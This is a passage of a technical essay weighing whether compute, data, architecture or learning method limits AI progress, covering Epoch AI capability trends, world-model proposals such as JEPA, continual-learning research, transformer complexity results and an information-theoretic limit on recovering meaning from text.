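According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1, so it only roughly coincides with the release of reasoning models. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it tested.

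Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 in November 2026. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, also gives this figure. The 14-point trend from September 2024 would have reached about 167. Part of the difference may come from a change of method, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical model for the index from November 4. For instance, Globaia puts the original GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the older table.

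Forecasters mostly underestimated this pace. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

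- Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. It did so in April.
- In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

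Most forecasters, including Todd, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment by now, but Todd may have been too optimistic about the companies' revenue.

These results should raise our confidence in people who expected scaling to keep working and lower it in people who expected a plateau. They are weaker evidence about what caused the progress. Todd credits pretraining, reinforcement learning, run-time compute and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The first three use compute, but pretraining and reinforcement learning also use data, and all four depend on methods that people had to invent.

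Some comparisons within Epoch's older table come closer to isolating one ingredient.

| Models compared | Main difference | Change in index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Size, with about the same training text | +10.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion parameters | Size, with about the same training text | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning and long reasoning, from the same pretrained base | +6.6 |
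| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro | More run-time compute | +3.0 |

The estimates allow only a rough check, because they are uncertain and the intervals for the second and fourth rows overlap. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At the rates in the two Llama rows, that growth would add between three and seven points a year, which is close to the trend for models without long reasoning but well short of 14 points. The rest must have come from other sources. The obvious candidates are reinforcement learning and run-time compute, along with better data and design.

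People outside the labs can't settle whether compute is the bottleneck by plotting scores against compute, because about half of the notable models have no compute estimate. Many of those are the newest leading models. Anthropic, for example, makes the top model on the index but none of the seven models with the highest compute estimates.

Even where a model's compute has been estimated, several things changed together. GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate on record, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Latent Space describes it as "lightly looped", an architectural change in which the model passes its internal representations through some of the same layers more than once. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI said at the launch that the model likely marks the onset of AGI. Even if OpenAI is right, we would not know which change mattered most.

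### Diminishing returns

Critics of the compute view can point to the scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in compute costs ten times as much as the last and cuts the loss by a similar small fraction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and once one of the strongest believers in scaling, said in November 2025 that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

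OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, became the standard example. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* says it used nearly ten times the compute of GPT-4, but many people found it underwhelming. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch, who believes OpenAI considered it a "big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

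On Epoch's index, however, GPT-4.5 did about as well as the earlier trend would suggest. It scored 137.6, the highest of any model without long reasoning at the time. That was 11 points above the original GPT-4, released two years before, and the trend of six points a year would give 12. But o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier. Pretraining was still improving models at its old rate, while long reasoning, a new use of compute, was improving them faster.

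GPT-5 seemed to confirm the critics' case, but it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue that pattern.

Epoch AI explains this by saying that extra money brought better returns when spent on post-training, but OpenAI could not yet apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Experiments on large models are slow and expensive, good post-training data take time to collect, and OpenAI faced pressure from competitors. The comparison also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

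Epoch correctly predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra used about as much as the old trend had implied for GPT-5, but the gains were mixed. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on Epoch's index at launch, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 on its own general index, but found that Astra scored two points higher on coding tasks with a third of the tokens. Some of the extra training may have gone into reaching the same answers with less reasoning at run time, which a capability score does not measure.

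GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that new techniques don't matter much, since one family of techniques was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* offers a partial defense of his claim. It cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining, and quotes Amodei's explanation that earlier models "weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). If so, the techniques worked only because the models had already been scaled up, and both scale and research were necessary.

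### When compute makes data

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to say whether compute or data is the bottleneck. A model attempts a math problem a thousand times, a program checks the answers, and the successful attempts become training material that no person wrote. A lab can also have a large model write training text for a small one. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used for the large model should count as training compute for the small one, in which case a gain from better data would also be a gain from compute.

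Compute produces the attempts, but the standard for a correct answer comes from the checker. In mathematics, a program can easily apply that standard millions of times. No program can check whether a redesigned bathroom is what a particular client had in mind, so more attempts would not reveal what the client wanted.

Patel asked Amodei why companies build special exercises to teach models to use Slack if models will soon learn on the fly as people do. Amodei answered that the exercises are meant to produce general skill, and that labs already see "substantial generalization" from tasks a program can check to tasks it can't. He said he could be wrong if models master everything checkable and much, but not all, of that skill carries over to other tasks. Epoch tested models on its own staff's work, and the models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgment. So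 far, that result is closer to the outcome Amodei considers unlikely.

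## The case that architecture or the learning method is the bottleneck

People who blame the design of current systems expect their weak judgment to persist however much compute labs add. They make at least four different claims:

- Systems should predict how a situation will develop in an abstract representation and plan with those predictions, instead of predicting every token.
- Systems should work out the hidden states of the world that gave rise to a text, instead of modeling the text.
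- Systems should keep learning after training ends.
- The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token.

Only the claim about transformers concerns architecture in the narrow sense. The others are mostly about what a system learns to predict and when it learns. Architecture can matter, since replacing older designs with transformers saved a measurable amount of compute.

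### Predicting in an abstract space

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and now chairs the company AMI Labs, proposes the best-known alternative. He explained it to Google's James Manyika in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

LeCun's argument starts from a difference between text and video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a slab hanging from a crane is equally likely to swing left or right. If a model must output a single frame and is penalized for the squared error in each pixel, it does best by averaging the two outcomes, so it draws a half-transparent slab in both places. It also has to guess at details it cannot predict, such as the dust. LeCun wants a learner to discard such details, much as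 the gas law PV = nRT ignores the positions of individual molecules.

His proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Training on video usually goes like this:

1. The training program hides large parts of a clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible parts into a representation, s_x.
3. A second encoder processes the whole clip and produces a representation of the hidden parts, s_y.
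4. A predictor takes s_x and the positions of the hidden parts, and outputs a guess at s_y.
5. The loss is the distance between the guess and s_y. The program adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce it, and never asks for the missing pixels.
6. The second encoder's parameters move a small step toward the first encoder's.

The encoders could reach zero loss without learning anything by giving the same list of numbers for every clip, a failure researchers call collapse. Updating the second encoder only by slow copying usually prevents this. *LeJEPA* (2025), by Randall Balestriero and LeCun, replaces slow copying with a penalty that pushes the representations of different inputs to spread out equally in every direction, which a constant output cannot do.

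To plan, the system needs a predictor that also takes an action as input: s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). Someone supplies a picture of the goal, and the system encodes it. The system then searches for a series of actions whose predicted end state is closest to the encoded goal, carries out the first action, observes the result and repeats the search.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran, Adrien Bardes and colleagues described in 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could control robot arms in labs it had no recordings from, and picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. *LeWorldModel* (Maes and colleagues, 2026) is much smaller, with about 15 million parameters, and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders,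 with competitive results on simple control tasks. These results show that JEPAs can learn useful predictions, in LeWorldModel's case with little compute. But the tasks they were tested on are very different from the office work and mathematics that language models do.

The argument about blurred frames also applies only to some generators. A diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into an image in small steps, doesn't have to compute an explicit distribution over all frames. It can draw one sample in which the slab swings left and another in which it swings right. LeCun could reply that the model still uses compute on the dust, but whether that waste matters at large scale is an empirical question.

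LeCun also objects that a pure language model produces one token after another without searching for an answer, whereas a planner compares possible solutions before choosing one. He accepts that some systems generate many answers and select the best, but he calls this a primitive kind of search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. He would prefer systems to search among abstract representations rather than strings of words.

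His other complaint is that labs rely on experts to write model answers. There is no limit to the questions people can ask, so a model that seems brilliant can fail on one that nobody thought to cover. This is partly a complaint about data. A new architecture would solve the problem only if it generalized better from the same examples.

### Recovering the states behind a text

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, apply a similar idea to language. They treat a text x as a partial observation of a hidden state s, with probability P(x|s). In the sentence "He dropped the glass, and it shattered," the first state is the glass whole and in his hand, the action is letting go, and the next state is the glass broken and on the floor. They want a learner to recover these states and the rule that connects them, an approach they call latent dynamics inference.

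The mapping between states and sentences is many-to-many, so one sentence can fit many states. Alaswad and colleagues conclude that more text may not resolve this ambiguity unless the learner also has a built-in preference among states.

Bayes' rule shows why:

P(s|x) ∝ P(x|s) × P(s)

The builder's shout of "Slab!" is equally likely whether he wants a slab or is giving a warning, so P(x|s) is the same for both meanings and hearing the shout doesn't change a listener's estimate of which he means. A listener who was already 95% confident that builders want slabs remains so, and will be right 95% of the time if that expectation is accurate. A good prior can therefore substitute for missing data, but a designer who builds in the 95% usually has to get it from data about builders.

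They also say that text tends to leave out exact quantities, simultaneous events and private experience, but reliably records causes, sequences, norms and intentions. Including intentions is surprising, because the case for missing meaning depends on text leaving many of them out. They don't test these claims. The claim about intentions is probably right for novels, which often explain why characters act, but wrong for most work emails.

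Their experiment uses an invented game called FLUX, which begins with five cells holding the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1 and 2. Players take turns doubling a number or halving it, rounding down, and a cell that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one cell is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three cells are left, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

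A language model turned the game's written rules into a simulator, and a reinforcement learning agent practiced in it for 30,000 games. The agent then played GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had only the rules and the current board. The agent won 79% of the games and the language models won 11%. Most of the remaining games were attributed to invalid moves. The language models lost track of the total and sometimes chose cells that no longer existed.

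Alaswad and colleagues present this as an illustration, and it is a weak one. Only the agent had practiced, and all three language models it played were old by the time the paper appeared in May 2026. The models also saw the full board at every turn, so the game has no hidden state to recover and does not test the many-to-many problem. The trained agent lost every game it played as the Shrinker against a hand-written rule that looked only one move ahead, which suggests that the game's balance affected the results as much as having a world model did.

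A language model read a paragraph of rules and wrote a working simulator of the game. The experiment takes this step for granted, but it may be the most interesting one. An agent that can run code could write the same simulator and use it to plan, without any change to its architecture.

The paper also repeats a common argument that errors compound. If a model stays on track with probability p at each token, it is still on track after n tokens with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per token, that is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The calculation assumes mistakes are permanent. Models that reason at length often notice a mistake and go back, so p is a poor predictor of whether they will finish a long task.

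### Learning by acting

Benjamin Spiegel, a PhD candidate at Brown University, puts interaction first. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, he argues that joining models of text, images and actions will not produce general intelligence in the near term, because the combined system won't be able to repair a car or untie a knot.

Spiegel thinks language models may get by without understanding what words refer to. For example, "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, but anyone who has seen a fridge knows it is wrong. A learner that had never seen one could still reject the sentence by inventing separate grammatical categories for fridges and apples, with a rule that allows apples in fridges but not the reverse. With enough text, it could learn a huge number of such rules. Spiegel suspects that language models do roughly this, because predicting the next token rewards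 any shortcut that is easier to learn than a model of the world.

Spiegel also disputes a popular reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, that researchers should assume nothing about structure. Convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, are built on the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. The design of transformers assumes that distant words can be relevant to each other. Designers of multimodal systems also make assumptions, for example that images and text need separate processing, but Spiegel thinks these are bad ones. He proposes a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around.

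The shared perception and action systems are a matter of design, but Spiegel's argument is also about data. Spiegel says that scaling worked for text and images because the world already contained plenty of both, and that the equivalent for a body would need "forms of embodiment data that we simply don't have". If someone recorded that data and an ordinary transformer learned to untie knots from it, then what was missing would have been data.

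Interaction also differs from an ordinary dataset because the learner chooses what to try. If workers on a building site wear helmets whenever a slab hangs overhead, someone who only watches might wonder whether the helmets cause the slabs to appear. They could find out by putting on a helmet when no slab is overhead. Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y when X is observed, and P(Y|do(X)) for the probability of Y when someone makes X happen. Alaswad and colleagues concede that a world model trained only on passive recordings may still learn false causes. LeCun gives the example of babies in high chairs, who repeatedly throw toys on the floor at about eight months, when they are learning about gravity.

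The case for interaction is mostly about how a system gets its data. Labs already follow part of this advice when they let models run code and see the results. Models have far less experience acting in kitchens and workshops, which fits their uneven skills today. Claude's success with the simulated robot on RoboDojo suggests that some of what models learn from text and software carries over to controlling a body.

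### Weights that stop changing

A model's parameters usually stay fixed once training ends. If a client says on Monday that "modern" to her means "no visible handles", the model can use the remark while it remains in the context. In a new session on Friday, the remark is gone unless some software saved a note, whereas a human designer would have learned something about her taste.

Labs can't simply leave training switched on, because the same parameters serve many skills and an update for one can damage others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured it in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). After they taught a model new facts by ordinary fine-tuning, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89%. When they trained only a small add-on to the model, the score fell by 71%. They then used a model with a large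 bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. This model learned as much, but its score fell by only 11%.

Others have changed what the model trains on. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that led to better answers. After training on its notes, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. It still forgot earlier passages as it trained on later ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues used a model that was given a demonstration to teach a copy that wasn't, and the copy learned several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones.

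A more radical approach is to have the model keep training on whatever it is reading. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues tried this in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025). Their three-billion-parameter model gained as much from longer texts as a standard transformer did and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens, though it was worse at finding exact details. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, builds a similar idea into the architecture, some parts of which change faster than others.

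These methods suggest that researchers can reduce forgetting, but none of the experiments comes close to months of learning on the job. Amodei suggested in his February 2026 interview with Patel that models may not need such learning. He said a context of a million tokens already holds the equivalent of days of human learning, which may be enough when combined with what models learn in training. Days are still far less than the years an employee spends getting to know a company.

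A better learning method would also supply some of the data about meaning that text leaves out. A system that learned continually from its own work would see clients reject designs and explain why.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer with 100 layers has 100 rounds of computation to choose the next token, whether the question is easy or hard. If the question describes a stack of five numbered slabs and a long list of instructions that each rearrange the stack, the model has to combine the whole list in those 100 rounds to say which slab ends up on top.

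In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve the problems in TC⁰ if their gates can take a majority vote. The slab problem is among the hardest in another class, NC¹, whose circuits get deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can solve the slab problem in one pass for lists of every length.

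Most complexity theorists think they differ, but this is a conjecture, and the result about slabs depends on it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results by an internal OpenAI model as of October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none of their titles indicates a proof of it. Widely shared beliefs in this field can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, was 2, but in November OpenAI's AI proved that it is 9/4.

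Some limits of the transformer architecture have been proven. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't follow a chain of that many lookups unless the lists of numbers it computes with get much longer as the input grows. A chain of three lookups might be finding a slab's supplier, then the supplier's bank, then the bank's city.

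These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they may matter little at realistic lengths. A model can combine the slab instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only 20 rounds for a million instructions. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that transformers can use such shortcuts. So in principle, 100 layers would be enough for any list that fits in the context, although training might not find the solution.

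Writing out the steps removes much of the limit. After each instruction, the model writes down the new order of the slabs and reads it back, so it only has to apply one instruction at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps, assuming a slightly idealized form of attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones.

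- If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve the slab problem and any other that needs only a fixed amount of memory.
- If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These gains do not depend on whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. But the theorems only show that suitable parameters exist. A model still has to learn which steps to write, and labs teach this with reinforcement learning. Labs therefore first addressed a limit of the architecture with a training method that uses more compute. The looping reported for GPT-6 Astra, which adds rounds of computation before each token, addresses the same limit by changing the architecture.

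A separate group of results, about how long attention takes to run, lost its support in October 2026. Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. Several papers argued that no method could do much better, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), a conjecture about how hard it is to decide whether a logical formula can be true.

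- Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues, in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2023), argued that computing standard attention takes quadratic time, even approximately.
- Josh Alman and Zhao Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023), found a fast approximation for cases where the numbers involved are small, and used SETH to argue that none exists when they are larger.
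- Alman and Hantao Yu, in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), argued that any faster architecture must fail at some tasks that transformers can do, such as finding the two most similar documents in a large set.

SETH holds that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, where each clause has k terms, in time 2^((1−ε)n) for n variables. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that beats this bound for every fixed k. SETH had also implied that no algorithm could find two vectors at right angles among n vectors in much less than n² steps, and links of this kind connect SETH to the bounds on attention. Computational Complexity notes that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, but the bounds on attention now need another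 assumption, such as the claim about vectors, assumed directly.

The refutation doesn't make any model faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also doesn't affect the results about TC⁰, chains of lookups, and written steps, since none of them assumed SETH. If anything, it helps critics of the transformer. Alman and Yu's paper had been an argument for keeping the transformer's compute-heavy attention, and designers of architectures that need less compute no longer have to answer that argument in its original form.

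### What became of the critics' predictions

The main reply to all four claims is that systems built around transformers keep doing things critics expected them not to do. Two of these failed predictions are specific enough to check.

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" would fail, because no text contains that information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that within about a year of LeCun's prediction, GPT-4 could easily reason about such things. LeCun's argument was about missing data, so GPT-4's success also counts against strong versions of the claim that text leaves out ordinary knowledge of the world.

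In May 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favors combining neural networks with explicit rules, published a list of five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. One was to take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and convert them into a form a computer can check. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Converting one proof doesn't show that a system could convert any proof, but few proofs are harder, so the prediction already looks wrong.

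AI's progress in mathematics also surprised people who had no objection to the architecture. Gasarch (2026) writes in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations* that on September 1, 2026, he and Fortnow agreed that AI might not solve a Millennium Prize Problem "for a while". A week later, OpenAI announced a solution to one. By then, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least ten years. By late November, Aaronson wrote that the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like last week's news.

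Critics can fairly answer that these are not the systems they were criticizing. LeCun objected to pure language models, and labs have since added long written reasoning, practice with a checker and selection among many attempts. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which also refutes the hypothesis, credits "an internal research Claude model", which leaves open how far the model's design departs from an ordinary transformer. If the additions account for much of the success, the critics were right that next-token prediction was not enough by itself, though they misjudged how much would have to change.

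Mathematics is also the field where a program can most easily check answers, and it requires no knowledge of physical objects. LeCun still holds that current AI is far behind animals in understanding the physical world and in planning. He also expects AI to be a tool for scientists "for a long time", with people deciding what it should work on. The famous results of 2026 don't contradict that forecast, because they were solutions to problems people had already posed.

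## How much of a speaker's meaning text can carry

The two building sites with identical transcripts are an extreme case of a general problem. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) proves an upper limit on how often any system can work out the intended meaning of a single utterance from its words alone. The limit applies to a model of any size or design, and to a person reading the same words. Whether the theorem also limits what a model can learn from billions of documents is a separate question, and it matters more for the claim that AI lacks data about meaning.

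### Uncertainty in bits

The theorem measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the builder's shout of "Slab!" is equally likely to be a request or a warning, the assistant is one bit uncertain about what he means, because the answer to one yes-or-no question would settle it. Four equally likely meanings make two bits, and eight make three. When the probabilities are unequal, the entropy is

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

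Here M is the speaker's meaning, p(m) is the probability of a particular meaning m, and the sum runs over all possible meanings. If 90% of the shouts are requests, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, since the assistant would usually be right to guess "request".

H(M|U) is the average uncertainty someone still has about the meaning after learning the utterance U. The reduction in uncertainty, H(M) − H(M|U), is the mutual information between meaning and utterance, I(M;U).

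### A model of one message

Cheng and Cotterell describe communication with four main variables:

- M is the meaning that the speaker intends.
- C is the context, which includes everything except the current utterance, such as the surroundings and the earlier conversation.
- U is the utterance.
- Z is a representation of the utterance, such as the numbers a language model computes from it.

The context C influences the meaning M that the speaker wants to convey, and the speaker chooses words U to suit both. A human listener then guesses M from U and C, while a decoder, meaning any procedure that turns a representation into a guess, has only the representation Z. The model covers a single turn, so nobody can ask the speaker to explain. It also assumes that speaker and listener share a context, which real people often don't.

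The uncertainty that the words leave has two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about a speaker's meaning that remains for someone who knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the uncertainty that the context removes. If "Slab!" is equally likely to be a request or a warning, the word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about which is meant. An assistant who can see whether a slab is slipping off the crane has no uncertainty, so the context removes one bit.

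### The ceiling on correct guesses

The theorem applies Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose there are K possible meanings and a decoder is wrong with probability e. Someone who has seen its guess could find the true meaning in two steps. They would first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer supplies at most H₂(e) bits, where H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "no" with probability e. If the guess is wrong, K − 1 meanings remain, and picking out the right one takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Together these have to cover all the uncertainty that the words left:

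H(M|U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(K − 1)

The model computes its representation Z from the text U, so Z can't contain more information about the speaker's meaning than U does. This limit holds for every possible representation, including one from a perfect learner with unlimited data.

Take ten possible meanings and words that leave one bit of uncertainty. The lowest possible error rate is the solution of

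1 = H₂(e) + e log₂ 9

which is e ≈ 0.135, since H₂(0.135) is about 0.57 and 0.135 × 3.17 is about 0.43. No decoder can be right more than about 86% of the time.

The best decoder often does much worse than the 86% ceiling. If every utterance leaves two equally likely meanings, the remaining uncertainty is again one bit, but no decoder can be right more than half the time. A decoder reaches 86% only if one meaning has a probability of about 86% and the other nine share the rest equally.

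Cheng and Cotterell also offer a version for meanings that vary continuously, such as colors, where a guess counts as right if it falls within a tolerance ε of the true meaning. They place markers at least 2ε apart, assign each meaning to its nearest marker, and apply Fano's inequality to the task of guessing the marker. The argument relies on the claim that any guess within the tolerance has the same nearest marker as the true meaning, which is false near the boundary between two markers.

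For example, suppose the builder wants a slab placed along a one-meter wall, the tolerance is 20 cm, and the markers are at 0, 40 and 80 cm. If he wants it at 19 cm half the time and at 21 cm the other half, an assistant who always puts it at 20 cm is always within the tolerance. But 19 cm is nearest the marker at 0 and 21 cm is nearest the marker at 40, so the assistant has one bit of uncertainty about which marker is meant, and the formula gives a ceiling of 77%. The version for a finite list of meanings is sound, but this example shows that the continuous version is wrong as stated, and its ceilings are rough estimates at best.

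### Subtitles and color chips

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the theorem on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and 15 symbols. Ten of the symbols had fixed meanings, while the meaning of the other five depended entirely on the context. As speakers used more of the context-dependent symbols, the ceiling fell, and so did the accuracy of a small neural network that saw only the symbols. The network stayed under the ceiling in every language, but it had to if the calculation was right, so the experiments on real language are more informative about how much people leave unsaid.

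One of these used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can supply it. After dinner, "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 short lines from television subtitles. Each line had one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3% of the lines. They fed single lines to six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small network to predict which of 12 pronouns the speaker meant from each model's internal representation.

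A simple baseline that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" was right 85% of the time. Cheng and Cotterell give the ceiling as 0.93 in their chart and 0.94 in their text. All six models scored below the ceiling and did little better than the baseline.

These percentages make the task look easier than it is, because four fifths of the lines contain the pronoun. An overall accuracy of 85% means getting only about 26% of the dropped pronouns right, while the ceiling corresponds to 65% to 70%. The models may have done badly because the lines contain few clues, as Cheng and Cotterell suggest, or because small models missed clues that were there. Cheng and Cotterell accept that larger models might come closer to the ceiling.

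The ceiling is also doubtful. Cheng and Cotterell seem to have calculated it from only 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and a blank, without using the other words in the line. Those words can help, since a question, for instance, is more likely to be about "you". A decoder that used those words could in principle exceed this ceiling without contradicting the theorem.

Three of the six models had also trained on images, but in this test they received only text. Their results suggest that training on images does not help much with an isolated line. The test did not measure whether seeing the scene would have helped.

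The color experiment used a game that Will Monroe and colleagues designed for *Colors in Context* (2017). A speaker and a listener see the same three color chips, and the speaker describes one, for example as "darkish red", so that the listener can pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly and had the models predict the color from the description alone. With a tolerance of 0.2 on three color dimensions that each run from 0 to 1, they estimated a ceiling of 0.70, and all six models stayed below it. This ceiling comes from the flawed continuous version. It is also not an independent limit, because they estimated it with a classifier built on language models' own representations.

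The human listeners in the original game could see the chips. They were right 97% of the time when the colors were far apart, 90% in an intermediate condition and 83% when the colors were close. Choosing among three chips is easier than locating a color in the whole color space, so these figures can't be compared directly with 0.70, but they show that people sometimes fail even with the full context. Cheng and Cotterell excluded the failed rounds from their data.

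### What the voice adds

Subtitles also leave out how the actors said their lines. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) estimated how much information is in prosody, the pitch, speed and loudness of speech. They trained GPT-2 models to predict a feature of a sentence, such as sarcasm, from its transcript, and speech models to predict the same feature from the recording. The difference in how well the models predicted it estimates what the voice adds.

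| Feature | Source | Information in audio compared with text | Added by the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 690 lines from television comedies | More than 10 times as much | 0.20 bits |
| Emotion, in ten categories | Podcasts | More than 10 times as much | 0.46 bits |
| Whether the sentence is a question | Podcasts, without punctuation | 2.4 times as much | 0.38 bits |

Text conveys questions better than sarcasm because English marks most questions with word order or a word such as "where". English has no such marker for sarcasm, so "I really love this place!" could be sincere or sarcastic.

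Half of the comedy lines were sarcastic, so there was one bit of uncertainty about whether a given line was sarcastic. The recording removed about 0.22 bits of it, and the transcript only about 0.02. If these estimates are right, Fano's inequality limits accuracy on a single line to about 77% for a listener and just under 60% for a reader, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison probably understates how much meaning text can carry. It used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and a stronger model might get more information from the same words. Yadavalli and colleagues also used single sentences. They expect earlier dialogue to help a reader a lot and a listener less, because most of what the voice adds is in the sentence itself. For example, a reader can more easily recognize "I really love this place!" as sarcastic after reading about cockroaches in the kitchen.

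### Putting the context back

Language models rarely have to work from one sentence. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, but a chatbot usually receives it along with the latest message. Suppose we divide the context C into the text T that a model can read and the rest, R, which might include the speaker's face, the room and things two colleagues once said over lunch. The value of the context then divides too:

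I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;R|U,T)

The model has access to everything in the first term. It lacks only the information in R that T doesn't already provide, and giving it pictures or sound reduces what is missing.

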